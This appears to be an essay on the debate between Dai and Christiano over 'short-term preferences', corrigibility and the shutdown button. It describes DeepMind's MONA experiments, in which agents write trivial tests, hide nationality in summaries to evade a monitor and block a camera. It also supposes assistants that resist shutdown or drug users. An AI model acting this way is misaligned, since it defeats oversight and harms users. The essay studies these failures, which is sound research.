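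Dai found "good for the user" very confusing because it seemed to mean good for her in the long run. Christiano had earlier warned that asking which behaviour is best according to a list of the user's values would never be robustly corrigible. He answered Dai that estimating the user's values and then optimising for them was much worse than optimising for what she wants. He said one natural way to optimise for what she wants is to get into a good position to influence the world and ask her later. By "good for the user", he meant pursuing the kinds of resources she thinks are valuable, without drawbacks she would consider serious.

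Maya doesn't think the ports are valuable. Dai asked what happens when a user fails to see the value of a resource, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano answered that the user doesn't have to see it. If Maya expects that what her rivals are gathering will prove more useful than what her own AI is gathering, then by her own judgment her AI would do better to do what they are doing.

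Dai replied with an example from chess. If he were playing against a superhuman AI, he would know that it was getting into better positions, but this wouldn't help him do the same. He could only hand over every decision to his own AI, which would optimise directly for winning rather than for any short-term preferences he had about how to win. Christiano had already said that he probably wouldn't have time to continue, and this part of the exchange ended there.

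In the chess example, whether an act-based agent can take over all the moves depends on what counts as a short-term preference. Dai assumed that wanting to win the game doesn't count. But if "make me money" does, "win this game" surely does too, and the agent can take over. In the Arbital essay, Christiano had put winning about halfway between preferring a particular move and wanting a fulfilling life, but he hadn't said where the narrow preferences stopped.

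### One term in two arguments

After the reply about the car company, Dai made his most serious charge, that the vagueness of "short-term preferences" allowed Christiano to equivocate. He thought Christiano meant "really narrow preferences" when he argued that his AI was safe and much broader ones when he argued that it was competitive. Dai added that this was probably unintentional. In the same comment, he asked Christiano to prioritize a definition.

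Nobody in the thread wrote the two arguments out in full, but the one for safety would go roughly like this:

1. An act-based agent serves its user's short-term preferences.
2. These preferences are about modest things, close to what she is already doing.
3. Even a rough model of her will get such preferences nearly right, and she can recognise most of the remaining mistakes.
4. So the agent's errors stay small enough for her to correct.

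The argument for competitiveness begins with the same premise:

1. An act-based agent serves its user's short-term preferences.
2. These preferences include gaining flexible influence.
3. An AI that pursues influence with all its ability will gain about as much as an unaligned AI with similar resources.
4. So people who use act-based agents will roughly keep their share of influence over the future.

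The second premise differs between the two readings. For the modest reading, Dai quoted Christiano's essay on ambitious and narrow value learning, in which the AI learns that its user is "trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday" and "does not make any effort to pursue wildly different short-term goals". The Arbital essay *Act based agents* also supports this reading. It describes systems that "only have as much foresight as the user", in a process that remains "necessarily comprehensible to humans".

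Christiano's phrase from September 2019, "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", supports the broad reading. The idea predates his answer to Dai. The essay with the Tuesday appointment also says that an AI could help its user acquire resources and stay in effective control, and the 2017 essay on corrigibility says much the same. Dai knew this, since he had guessed "gain resources" and "keep me in control" in the comments on Hubinger's post. So he was right that Christiano used the term in two ways, but wrong that the earlier writings supported only the modest one.

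An equivocation defeats a pair of arguments only if no single reading of the phrase can support both. The modest reading clearly can't, because an assistant could arrange all of Maya's meetings perfectly and still leave all the ports to her rival.

The broad reading does better. Part of Christiano's case for safety was that even an AI with a very poor model of its user can guess that she doesn't want it to kill or manipulate her. That seems just as easy to guess when the AI is gathering influence as when it is booking a room. The other part, that she notices its mistakes and corrects them, is harder to support. If buying the ports was a mistake, she may not find out for ten years. By then the AI may have made thousands of other decisions that depend on it, and some of the money will be gone for good.

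Dai's charge therefore seems right about correction but less convincing about the most blatant kinds of harm. Christiano could use the broad reading throughout, but he would then need a new argument for why people's errors stay correctable when they can't follow what their AI is doing.

### Training steps and the AI people use

Christiano replied that by "preferences" he meant what people would prefer on reflection, rather than what they would say if asked. He also said that Dai had mistaken parts of a training process for the finished AI. Imitation, approval-direction and narrow value learning "are not intended to exceed the overseer's capabilities". They are candidates for the distillation step, in which a new AI learns to match a person working with AI helpers. The AI that people use learns from an even smarter overseer, whose judgements about resources "reflect everything that unaligned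 AIs know".

Suppose a person with AI helpers is three times as capable as a single helper, and distillation loses a third of that. Each round then doubles the AI's ability, because 3 × 2/3 = 2, and after five rounds it is 32 times as capable as at the start. The last AI can therefore be far better than Maya even though each AI in the series was "no better than its overseer", the team that trained it. It could know about the ports because its overseer knew about them.

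But if distillation loses two-thirds each time, the AI never improves, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. The reply depends on the training scheme working, and by then the scheme had little experimental support. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, the 2026 essay, rejects this part of Christiano's programme altogether and argues that AI systems built this way would be too weak to be much of a danger or much protection against one.

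The reply also changes who corrects the AI. An AI in the fifth round makes errors that *its overseer*, a person with a large number of AI copies, would recognise, but Maya may not. She is safe only if whatever made the early rounds safe survives the later ones. Christiano had argued in 2017 that corrigibility would survive, but people who followed his work weren't always sure what the main argument was. In the comments on Dai's 2019 *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification), one reader had gone back and forth between several reasons for expecting the scheme to avoid catastrophe: it starts from safe human imitation, corrigibility tends to correct itself, or new techniques might prevent worst-case failures.

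Dai didn't think the original essay read as though Christiano had meant this all along. It never mentions distillation. It describes all three designs by what "the user" would approve of, tell them to do or prefer, and it says that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of "the AI systems they are using". That sounds like a description of a finished assistant. The essay also calls limited foresight a "fundamental drawback" of the three designs, which would be an odd criticism of designs meant only as one step in building a more capable AI.

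The idea of building up ability in stages was there from the beginning. In *Act based agents*, users get help from other act-based agents, and *Approval directed agents* had already allowed for one system overseeing its successor. Still, a reader of *Act based agents* would naturally have thought that people would use the narrow designs directly. The distillation-step reply describes Christiano's 2019 plan better than it describes the essay.

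Christiano came close to saying this himself. When Dai asked whether a narrow learner would only do things that its user could understand, Christiano answered that he mostly thought of narrow value learning as a distillation step. He said an agent trained that way and used on its own was "probably not aligned+competitive" enough for the strategy-stealing argument to apply. This was a considerable retreat from his 2015 suggestion that a narrow learner pursuing resources with all its ingenuity need not be at much of a disadvantage.

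In the same comment, Christiano said that he didn't use "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably and had only ever used "narrow" about value learning. Dai said this cleared up a lot, but pointed to the Arbital essay, which introduces the three designs by their focus on "short-term instrumental preferences" and then has a section headed "What is 'narrow' anyway?" about how act-based agents differ from traditional ones. Christiano agreed that in that essay he had used "narrow" the way they were now using "short-term", contrary to what he had just said, and apologised for the confusion. *List of resolved confusions about IDA* records that the two terms are different and that he had once treated them as the same.

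The admission matters because Christiano wrote in the Arbital essay that he wasn't sure what "narrow" preferences were. If "narrow" there meant "short-term", he had already said that he didn't know exactly what short-term preferences were, and this was the term Dai was asking him to define.

The distillation-step reply does settle how to read the Tuesday appointment. In the 2019 plan, the example illustrates how one AI learns from its overseer, so Dai can't use that AI's timidity to show that the finished AI would be too timid to compete, and Christiano can't use it to show that the finished AI would be safe.

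## What "short" was said to mean, September 2019

The Tuesday appointment had been assigned to training, but Christiano still had to explain what "short-term preferences" meant for the AI people would actually use. He started with "preferences".

### Asking her now or after long thought

Christiano distinguished a person's preferences-as-elicited, which are what she says or shows if someone asks her now, from her preferences-on-reflection, which are what she would want after long and well-informed thought. He thought this was the most important ambiguity to clear up, and he believed that most people, like him, usually meant preferences-on-reflection.

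His reason was that users often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation. He asked what their preference for control could mean if it were limited to their present opinion. The same question applies to wanting to be well informed, since a badly informed person may not know it.

Suppose Maya's assistant has gradually rewritten her company's contracts so that only the assistant can renew them. Maya would still say she is in charge, because she signs everything. An AI that aims only to satisfy that judgment has given her all the control she wants. Christiano wanted the AI to use the idea of control that she would apply if she understood the contracts, and by that standard she is no longer in control.

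This is a good argument against an AI that counts a satisfied answer as success. It doesn't fully establish the reflective reading, because a person can want something now without knowing whether she has it. If Maya wants her office to be free of asbestos, a surveyor can find out whether it is, and nobody has to ask what she would want after a year of thought. Control is harder because no surveyor can measure it. When an AI drafts every contract Maya signs, someone has to work out what it would mean for her to be in charge, and her own considered view seems the natural place to look.

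Christiano didn't think reflection defined what a person really wants. He said "actual preferences" might have been a better term, and that their important property was that he would rather have an AI that satisfied them than any other kind. What he would say after some idealised process of reflection might differ from them, for example if his reflective self turned out to be selfish and opposed to his present values. He still thought reflection was the best available way to capture actual preferences, because any better method someone found could become part of the reflection.

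### Rice's six senses

None of this explained what "short" meant. Issa Rice, who had already questioned in wiki notes how large a single action could be, found the discussion confusing and listed six ways in which a preference might be short or long. The examples in the table are illustrations, and the last column summarizes Christiano's answers.

| Sense | Short | Long | Does "short" mean this? |
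|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tuesday's meeting | The company in ten years | Yes |
| Act or goal | Judge each email before it goes out | Choose emails to maximise the company's five-year success | Yes, and he took this to be basically the same as the time horizon |
| Amount of reflection | What Maya says today | What she would say after a month's thought | No. "On reflection" means long in this sense |
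| Depth of search | Compare three free rooms | Search thousands of ways to rearrange the building's bookings | No. This is about how good the AI is at optimising |
| *De dicto* or *de re* | Aim at whatever fruit Maya wants | Aim at oranges, which are what she wants | No. An AI could serve short-term preferences-on-reflection in either way |
| Understandable or evaluable | Maya follows the reason for a room swap | She and her AI helpers score a shipping deal that she can't follow herself | No. He didn't use these words in this way |

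Rice had guessed most of this, thinking that Christiano meant short in the first two senses and the fifth, and long in the others, with an exception to the short time horizon when the AI had to gather resources. In Christiano's simpler account, "short" implied nothing about the last four rows. He added that "short" and "long" weren't good words for those rows.

The sixth row matters most for competition with other AI systems. In the comments, Dai explained that an action is understandable if the human comes to understand the AI's reason for it herself, perhaps after other AIs have answered her questions or given her video lectures. It is evaluable if she runs, or takes part in, a procedure that scores it, whether or not she understands the reason. Dai had guessed that Christiano needed the evaluable kind for his AI to match superhuman strategies. Dai found support in another essay, *Concrete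 approval-directed agents*, in which an operator with AI helpers can judge proposals as if she were as smart as the helpers.

Christiano answered that this was a separate design. He thought a human with AI help might be a reasonable way to *capture* preferences-on-reflection, but he called this a hypothesis and didn't define preferences-on-reflection that way. So his definition doesn't require Maya to understand the ports purchase or specify the procedure that would score it.

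As Dai understood the notion, the AI should take an action if it could explain the action in a way that a hypothetical human, possibly with AI assistants, would judge to be good. The method of judging would come from a hypothetical deliberation, guided by what the AI had learned about how a real human wants to deliberate. Dai still wasn't sure who the hypothetical human was. It could be Maya judging by what she wants, an overseer judging by what he thinks she wants, or only a metaphor for a process that no longer looks much like a person.

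Christiano also said he didn't think the difference between short and long would be very important if an AI could estimate preferences-on-reflection perfectly. The difference mattered mostly because of the ways an AI could fail to do that.

### Junk food

Abram Demski, who made the point about brainwashing and approval-direction, couldn't see why "short" should include the time horizon. People like the taste of sweets and junk food, even on reflection, but hold back because of the later effects. An AI that served only their reflective preferences about the near future would ignore those effects and bring them sweets.

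Suppose a doughnut gives Maya 8 points of pleasure at lunch but takes away 6 points of health over the following years, while soup gives her 5 points of pleasure. An AI that counts only the next ten minutes ranks the doughnut higher, 8 to 5, but one that counts everything ranks the soup higher, 5 to 2.

A longer window only postpones the problem. Demski considered the possibility that "short" meant about 100 years, and noted that the AI would then disregard people's views about anything later. It might, for example, store toxic waste in drums that last 110 years. He thought it more sensible for "short" to mean only that the AI works from judgements of actions and has no long-run goal.

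Christiano replied that one of them had misunderstood the time-horizon sense, and that he saw no real difference between it and the second sense. He did mean preferences about the near future, but he would rank near-term events by their consequences, including much later ones. He hadn't realised that anyone might take him to mean things people want for their own sake in the near future. When he wrote about short-term preferences, he normally had in mind control, knowledge and acquiring resources.

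In terms Marklund and colleagues later used, Demski's junk-food AI ranks lunches by their reward, while Christiano wanted it to rank them by their value, which includes what comes next. The reply answers the objection, but it means the time horizon restricts very little. The AI chooses among things that could happen soon, but its reasons for choosing can concern any point in the future. Maya's hopes for the next fifty years can therefore affect which email goes out this afternoon, as long as they do so through a judgement of the email.

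### Three ways to rate a chess move

In a later discussion under *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, a commenter explained the reflective reading with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests before any search. Its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it chooses after searching through many possible continuations. A reply specified that, with a reasonable algorithm, enough reflection would lead to the true probability of winning given each move, and that there are intermediate amounts of reflection before that point.

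Suppose a chess player can either castle or take a knight. The knight is bait, and taking it lets the opponent trap her queen six moves later. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes she plays the rest of the game herself.

| Move | Material gained at once | Her snap rating, from 0 to 1 | True chance that she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the knight | 3 points | 0.75 | 30% |
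| Castle | 0 points | 0.55 | 60% |

Every column rates the next move, so all three are "short" in some sense. An AI that optimizes only for what happens on this turn takes the knight, the chess version of the doughnut. An AI that serves the preference she would express at a glance also takes the knight. The AI castles only if it serves the preference she would have on reflection.

Material and snap ratings can also lead to different moves. Suppose she could use her queen to take a pawn that another pawn defends. The capture gains 1 point at once, but any experienced player sees that she will lose the queen, so her snap rating might be 0.05. The AI should take the pawn if it goes by material, but castle if it goes by her snap rating.

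The chance of winning depends on who makes the remaining moves. A bishop sacrifice might win 95% of the time if a strong program takes over, but 20% if the player continues by herself. Castling might win 90% of the time with the program and 60% without it. The sacrifice is then slightly better than castling if the program finishes the game, but much worse if she does. The phrase "short-term preferences-on-reflection" doesn't specify which chance of winning an AI should use, although the choice greatly affects how ambitious its moves can be.

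If the program makes all the moves and always picks the move with the highest true chance of winning, it plays exactly like a program whose goal is to win. This is why Christiano could say the distinction hardly matters when the estimates are perfect. It matters when they are wrong. A program with a slightly wrong goal works towards that goal for the rest of the game, whereas a program that overrates one move makes that move and then rates the next position afresh. If its ratings are always wrong in the same direction, though, the result may be just as bad.

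### Looking ahead without planning ahead

Christiano's answer to Demski relied on being able to separate how far ahead the AI plans from how far ahead someone looks when judging what it does, two things that usually go together in machine learning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tested this at Google DeepMind. The paper, whose senior author was Rohin Shah, describes Christiano's 2014 approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target, which it formalises and turns into experiments.

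In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it the most reward in total, including rewards from later steps:

choose a to maximise r(s, a) + E[ v(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and v is the total reward the agent can expect from there. MONA drops v and puts someone else's judgement in its place:

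choose a to maximise r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may look as far ahead as he likes, but he must not wait to see what happens and score that. The agent gets nothing at this step for rewards it will collect later, so it has no reason to use this step to prepare for them.

The method targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. This grade counted a tenth as much as the share of the tests that the program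 passed.

Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivially easy set both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes 7 of the 10 thorough tests and all the easy ones. (These scores are invented and ignore some small penalties.) The total is 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 with the thorough set and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 with the easy set, so ordinary training pushes the agent towards easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.09 in both cases, so training does not push the agent towards easy tests.

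The agents behaved as this arithmetic suggests. The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and evaluated them on another 500. Agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones where the right answer was always the same. They got high measured scores but did badly on good tests they hadn't written. The MONA agents had lower measured scores but wrote better programs, even though both kinds of agent received the same feedback.

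Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers instructed it to be "a bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. This odd choice limits what we can learn from the set-up. Without the instruction, ordinary training still taught the model to cheat, but MONA didn't teach it anything new.

The gridworld experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a small board has to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when a box goes in, but if the agent pushes one box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and score twice. With invented step counts, doing the job properly in 8 steps earns 0.92, while blocking the camera and getting both boxes in takes 20 steps and earns 1.80.

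The researchers used the expected score of an agent that does the job properly as the approval. With accurate approval, an agent that planned only one step ahead pushed in a single box. When they let it plan further, it learned to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and the agent had to plan further ahead to do well. But even with a lot of noise, it did the job without cheating at some horizon.

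The clearest numbers come from neural networks that the DeepMind team trained in the same gridworld. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports them from the team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in none and did what they intended in 99.9%.

These results support one of Christiano's points, that an agent can act on a far-sighted judgement without planning far ahead itself. "Short" in the act-based sense therefore describes a real design choice. A MONA agent wouldn't bring Maya the doughnut, because the overseer can give that action a low score for its effect on her health. But the settings are tiny, and the two that used language models had only two steps.

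### Where the approval comes from

The second of those language-model settings shows why the overseer must not score outcomes. An agent summarised a loan application and then decided, from the summary alone, whether to accept it. The researchers had constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

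Agents with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of their descriptions. In one case, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical finances, but the agent described the English teacher's more doubtfully. The MONA agents didn't do this, and scored about as well as an honest agent could.

Farquhar and colleagues then let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each case and instead used its score as the approval for the summary. The agent still planned only one step, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone again, because the copy responded to it. The overseer has to judge a plan by how good it looks in advance, because if he only reports how well it scored, the faults in the scoring come back.

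The paper lists six sources of approval in roughly decreasing order of safety. The safest is an overseer who asks whether an action would help *him* finish the task. It is also the most restrictive, because he has to be able to complete the plan himself. The second, used in the main experiments, is an overseer who predicts how useful the action is given that the agent will continue. He might also delegate the prediction to a research team or to a prediction market, where people bet on results. In the last, he carries out the whole plan in the real world and scores the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

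Delegation makes more plans available but also brings a new risk. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score so well.

Two theorems also describe how capable a MONA agent can be. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the agent behaves optimally. If it equals the expected future reward when a particular expert takes over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the chess example, the first kind of approval is a rating that assumes the strong program will play the rest of the game, and the second assumes the player will. The second theorem also gives approval an advantage over imitation, because an imitator can at best equal the expert.

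Real overseers won't give ideal approval. Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA agents to earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition, and to miss good strategies that nobody understands. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. That move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for much more capable ones.

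Heath's follow-up looked at what happens when the approval is learned by a machine. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference as approval. His best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

The comparison with the 99.9% isn't fair either, because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. So the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval would work with proper training. This matters for an act-based agent, which would have to predict most of its user's ratings.

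### A one-second horizon

Even an AI with a very short horizon could cause harm. In August 2019, in a comment on Hubinger's post on corrigibility, Demski imagined an AI that cares only about the next second. It would "happily consume all the world's resources in a half second" if that helped it achieve its goal in the other half. Its designers would have to make the horizon too short for anything like this, and he asked how short that would be.

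He thought designers should mostly try to get the system to do what people want, rather than adjust its goal to remove its reasons for making trouble. He compared such adjustments to locking an AI in a box, because designers have to predict how something smarter than them will deal with the obstacle. He allowed that a really good understanding of the problem might provide a solution.

Hubinger had a different use for short horizons. In amplification, a model learns to predict what a person will say after consulting that same model. If the model optimizes for future accuracy, it might give the person a blank answer, because people are easier to predict when they have learned nothing. A model that optimizes only for its current prediction has no incentive to do this. The short horizon therefore makes the system more useful, but Hubinger warned that a capable model might only pretend to have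 one.

Demski's example is a serious problem for an AI with a fixed goal and a deadline. It is less of a problem for an act-based agent, which would seize the world's resources only if it expected a high rating for doing so. The overseer's judgement might therefore protect people from such an agent, but the length of the window would not.

A MONA agent can still be dangerous within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model, the agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It does have an incentive to control its present approval, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. In the coding task, MONA would not stop an agent from cheating in one step by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

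They therefore advise designers to keep each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They say this might be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, but they don't know how severe. So Demski's question still has no numerical answer, and it is quite relevant to Christiano's examples, because "acquire flexible influence" is a very large step.

### Holding one reading fixed

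Dai had complained that "short-term preferences" had a narrow meaning in the argument for safety and a broad one in the argument for competitiveness. Christiano's answers make it possible to try one definition in both arguments. Under this definition, a user's short-term preferences are how she would, on reflection, rank the actions the AI could take next.

The premises about competitiveness are fairly plausible. If Maya would realize after enough thought that the small ports will be worth a fortune, buying them ranks high, whatever she thinks of them today. The AI can pursue influence because she would approve of each purchase. Nothing in the meaning of "short" prevents it from keeping up with its rivals, but it still has to predict her reflective ranking about as well as they predict what will pay off, and the strategy-stealing assumption has to be roughly true.

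The safety premises are less plausible on this reading, because short-term preferences are no longer modest and Maya can't rely on her own reaction to catch the AI's subtler mistakes.

Suppose the assistant proposes buying the ports and a chain of warehouses, and predicts that on reflection she would rate both 0.8. It is right about the ports, but on reflection she would give the warehouses only 0.1. Today she rates each 0.2. (These numbers are invented too.) She dislikes the good purchase and the bad one equally, so her reaction doesn't help the assistant find its error. If she vetoes both, her elicited preferences again decide the outcome, and her rival gets the ports.

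The DeepMind experiments suggest a safety premise that could replace the one about recognising mistakes. A MONA agent has no incentive to set up a later trick, even one that nobody would notice. If the assistant works like this, buying the warehouses wastes money but isn't the first step in a plan against her. This premise doesn't require her to spot anything, and it is compatible with the broad reading because it limits the agent's planning and leaves the overseer free to look decades ahead.

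This limits the agent to the foresight of whoever approves its actions. If the approver is Maya on an ordinary day, the agent won't buy the ports, just as it wouldn't play move 37. If the approver is a team of powerful AI advisers, the agent may buy them, but Maya then depends on those advisers to approve plans for reasons she would accept, not because they can foresee a high score.

So one reading can support both arguments if there is an overseer who sees about as far as the rival AI systems do and whose judgement is safe to rely on. Amplification was supposed to produce that overseer. Without it, the reflective reading defines what the AI should aim for but doesn't make a competitive AI safe.

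## Reflective preferences and the user's control of the AI, from late 2019

An AI that acts on the preferences Maya would have on reflection may buy ports that she now considers a waste of money. Later in the same discussion, Dai noticed that it might also refuse to turn off when she told it to.

### The shutdown button

"Corrigible" had a more concrete meaning before Christiano broadened it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong defined it in a 2015 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For them, a corrigible AI cooperates with whatever its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents normally have reasons to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. They listed four minimum requirements:

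1. The AI tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them, although most goals would give it a reason to.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

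None of these depends on what the programmers would think after a year of reflection. As Dai understood it, the original aim was that someone could always shut the AI off by physically pressing a button.

Suppose Maya presses the button because her assistant has been slow all morning. The assistant is halfway through negotiating a lease, and it predicts that on reflection she would prefer that it finish. If it serves her preferences-on-reflection, it has a reason to keep running. Dai pointed out that it would act against her whether its prediction was right or wrong. Ignoring the button breaks the first requirement, and disabling it so that she can't interrupt again would also break the fourth.

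Christiano replied that "corrigible" didn't mean serving someone's short-term preferences-on-reflection. A user has many such preferences, and one of them is probably that the AI be corrigible. If the user wouldn't want that on reflection, an act-based agent won't be corrigible. He said this was why his 2017 essay had claimed only that these agents *can* be corrigible.

He also thought that "shut down", like "remain in control", needed the reflective reading. Suppose Maya presses the button and the screen goes dark, but a copy of the assistant keeps running on a rented server. She would say the assistant was off, but she would change her mind if she knew about the server, so an AI that uses her considered idea of "off" has to stop the copy too. Reflection protects her control in this case, but the conflict Dai found arises when the AI also uses her reflective preferences to decide *whether*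 to turn off.

Christiano suggested that designers might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases for robustness, even where people wouldn't prefer it on reflection. This would settle the conflict in favour of the off button. But part of the appeal of act-based agents in 2017 was that they would accept an off button without special measures, because their users wanted one. If designers have to enforce corrigibility, they again need a method for doing so, a problem Soares and his co-authors had been unable to solve.

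### Something better, or a mistake

Christiano thought that, even without enforcement, it mattered that corrigibility was relatively easy to learn. He hoped this would leave three possibilities: the AI might behave corrigibly, do something that people would like even better on reflection, or make a predictable mistake about what they wanted, which a clever enough AI could avoid by understanding arguments like those he and Dai were having.

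He had made a similar claim to Dai earlier in the discussion. He wrote that if a well-calibrated AI that understood people decided not to be corrigible, "we should expect it to be right on average", so users shouldn't expect to be unhappy with its decision. Rice and Dai both found this confusing. People change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that follows Maya's reflective preferences will often do things the present Maya dislikes.

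She also can't distinguish an AI that is doing something better from one that is making a mistake. Either way, she presses the button and the AI carries on, perhaps with a good explanation.

Being right on average may not be enough either, because people are more likely to press the button when something has gone wrong. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 assistants have a badly mistaken model of their users. In a given month, users try to shut down half of the faulty assistants, and also 1% of the sound ones, which they would later regret. That makes 100 attempts on faulty assistants and 98 on sound ones. If every assistant feels equally sure that its user would regret the shutdown, and they all resist, they will be wrong about half the time. (These figures are invented.)

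Christiano could answer that a well-calibrated assistant would know this and turn off. That seems right, but it requires the assistant to judge its own reliability correctly, and the button is there in case it can't.

A better argument for him is that Maya would probably want, on reflection, a button that always works, even though she'll sometimes press it by mistake. If so, an AI that understands her will obey the button even when obeying is inconvenient. This is slightly awkward for an AI that chooses one action at a time, because each refusal might look sensible by itself, but together they would make the button useless. Each time it considered refusing, the AI would have to take into account that refusing makes the button less reliable.

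### How to reflect, and on whose behalf

Dai also objected that the ease of learning corrigibility wasn't enough to support Christiano's three possibilities. He had thought it was until he understood that "corrigible" and "serving short-term preferences-on-reflection" were different things. He came to think it also had to be relatively easy for the AI to learn how the user would want to reflect, and for designers to point the AI to the right person. He wasn't sure anyone had defended these assumptions or even stated them.

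Suppose the assistant correctly learns that Maya wants a working off button, then tries to predict what she would think after a year of reflection. It imagines her reading a series of arguments that the assistant finds persuasive and deciding that interrupting good work is irrational. The real Maya would have mentioned this to her sister, who would have laughed, and Maya would have kept the button. The assistant understood her present preference but wrongly predicted how she would reflect on it.

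The AI could also start the reflection from the wrong person. If Maya's office manager writes half her emails and is more ruthless than she is, the assistant may extrapolate the views of someone who doesn't exist. Dai gave the example of an AI that misjudges the user's state of mind and so starts the reflection in the wrong place. Dai's other, much stranger example was an AI that points to a user in an alien simulation.

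Neither kind of error looks like a predictable mistake. When the assistant wrongly believes that Maya likes early meetings, she complains the next morning, but she never carries out the year of reflection, so nobody finds out that the assistant predicted it wrongly. More data about Maya may help the assistant identify her, but it's less clear what data would show it how she ought to weigh arguments she has never heard.

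Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, even though nobody had clearly defined "the right thing". He added that this seemed like "the main way that you are going to fail".

This concession is important because his original argument for robustness relied on preferences that an AI with a poor model of its user could easily guess, such as not wanting to be manipulated. "She wants the button to work" is one of these if it describes what she wants now. On the reflective reading, the AI must also correctly guess that she would still want this after thinking about it, which is harder. Designers could tell the AI to assume that her wish for a working button survives reflection, but this is close to enforcing corrigibility.

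### People who are easier to model

Koen Holtman, who had written a paper on the shutdown problem, thought people were using "corrigibility" for two kinds of safety. He called the kind in the 2015 paper button-corrigibility. With button-corrigibility, people can change the AI's goal through a special act, such as pressing a button, and the designers make the AI indifferent to whether they do. The AI then has no reason to stop them or to find out why they might want to press the button.

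Christiano's kind of corrigibility, which Holtman called preference-learner-corrigibility, depends on the AI learning what people want and accepting corrections to what it has learned. Holtman wanted AI systems to have both kinds, as independent layers of protection.

His main worry about a benign act-based agent was that it might conclude that an accurate model of human preferences would be much easier to build and maintain if it first got everyone addicted to some extreme drug. Maya, for example, has hundreds of preferences, some of which conflict or change from week to week. If she were an addict, she might have only one, which her assistant could predict perfectly.

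On Christiano's account, the assistant shouldn't do this, because Maya would reject the plan if she considered it today. But in 2018 he also said that the AI should be corrigible to the *current* user. After the first few doses, the current user is an addict, and the AI may start from her preferences as an addict when it works out what she would want on reflection. Dai's condition about identifying the right person therefore also has to cover identifying her at the right time.

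Holtman's button could stop the assistant partway through only if someone still wanted to press it. A researcher who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* objected that an AI indifferent to its button could find other ways to influence people to give it more reward. He preferred what he called myopic agents, which consider only the reward in their current training episode.

Holtman agreed that a button-corrigible agent still looks for whatever scores highest. It might, for example, start a hobby club where people enjoy building petrol engines that it needs for its cars. He considered this kind of influence harmless, and the button was for correcting harmful kinds when people noticed them. He worried that an agent unable to consider long-term effects might be unsafe, and that it would be hard to make sure any AI it built was equally short-sighted.

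### Dai's list of resolved confusions

Dai kept forgetting these clarifications and returning to confusions he had already resolved, so he wrote *List of resolved confusions about IDA* partly to remind himself. The table summarizes the entries most relevant to the dispute over short-term preferences.

| Term or claim | How a reader might take it | Dai's clarification |
|---|---|---|
| "Preferences" | What the user says or shows now | Usually her "actual" preferences, such as those she would reach after long thought with AI help |
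| "Corrigibility" | Serving someone's short-term preferences | Roughly, letting her modify the AI. Serving her short-term preferences is one way to achieve this |
| "Act-based" | Acting much as a human would | Serving someone's short-term preferences-on-reflection |
| The AI learns that the user wants it to be corrigible | It will therefore be corrigible | It may not be, if it misjudges her actual preferences or they don't include corrigibility |
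| "Corrigible to the user" | The user can correct the AI | Misleading, because the AI also serves its developers and perhaps government agencies |

In the entry on "act-based", Dai said he understood the term to have once meant a simpler AI that tried to do the kind of thing a human would do. By 2019, most people used it for an AI designed to serve preferences-on-reflection, which he thought no longer seemed "particularly 'act-based'".

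A commenter on the list disliked the names for a different reason. He asked what to call whatever designers might accidentally train an AI to optimise for instead of people's real preferences. The answer was "short-term preferences-as-elicited". He thought it odd to give the plain name to the ideal and a longer, more confusing one to the common failure. The person who answered him agreed and said that, as far as he knew, Christiano had never explained the choice in detail.

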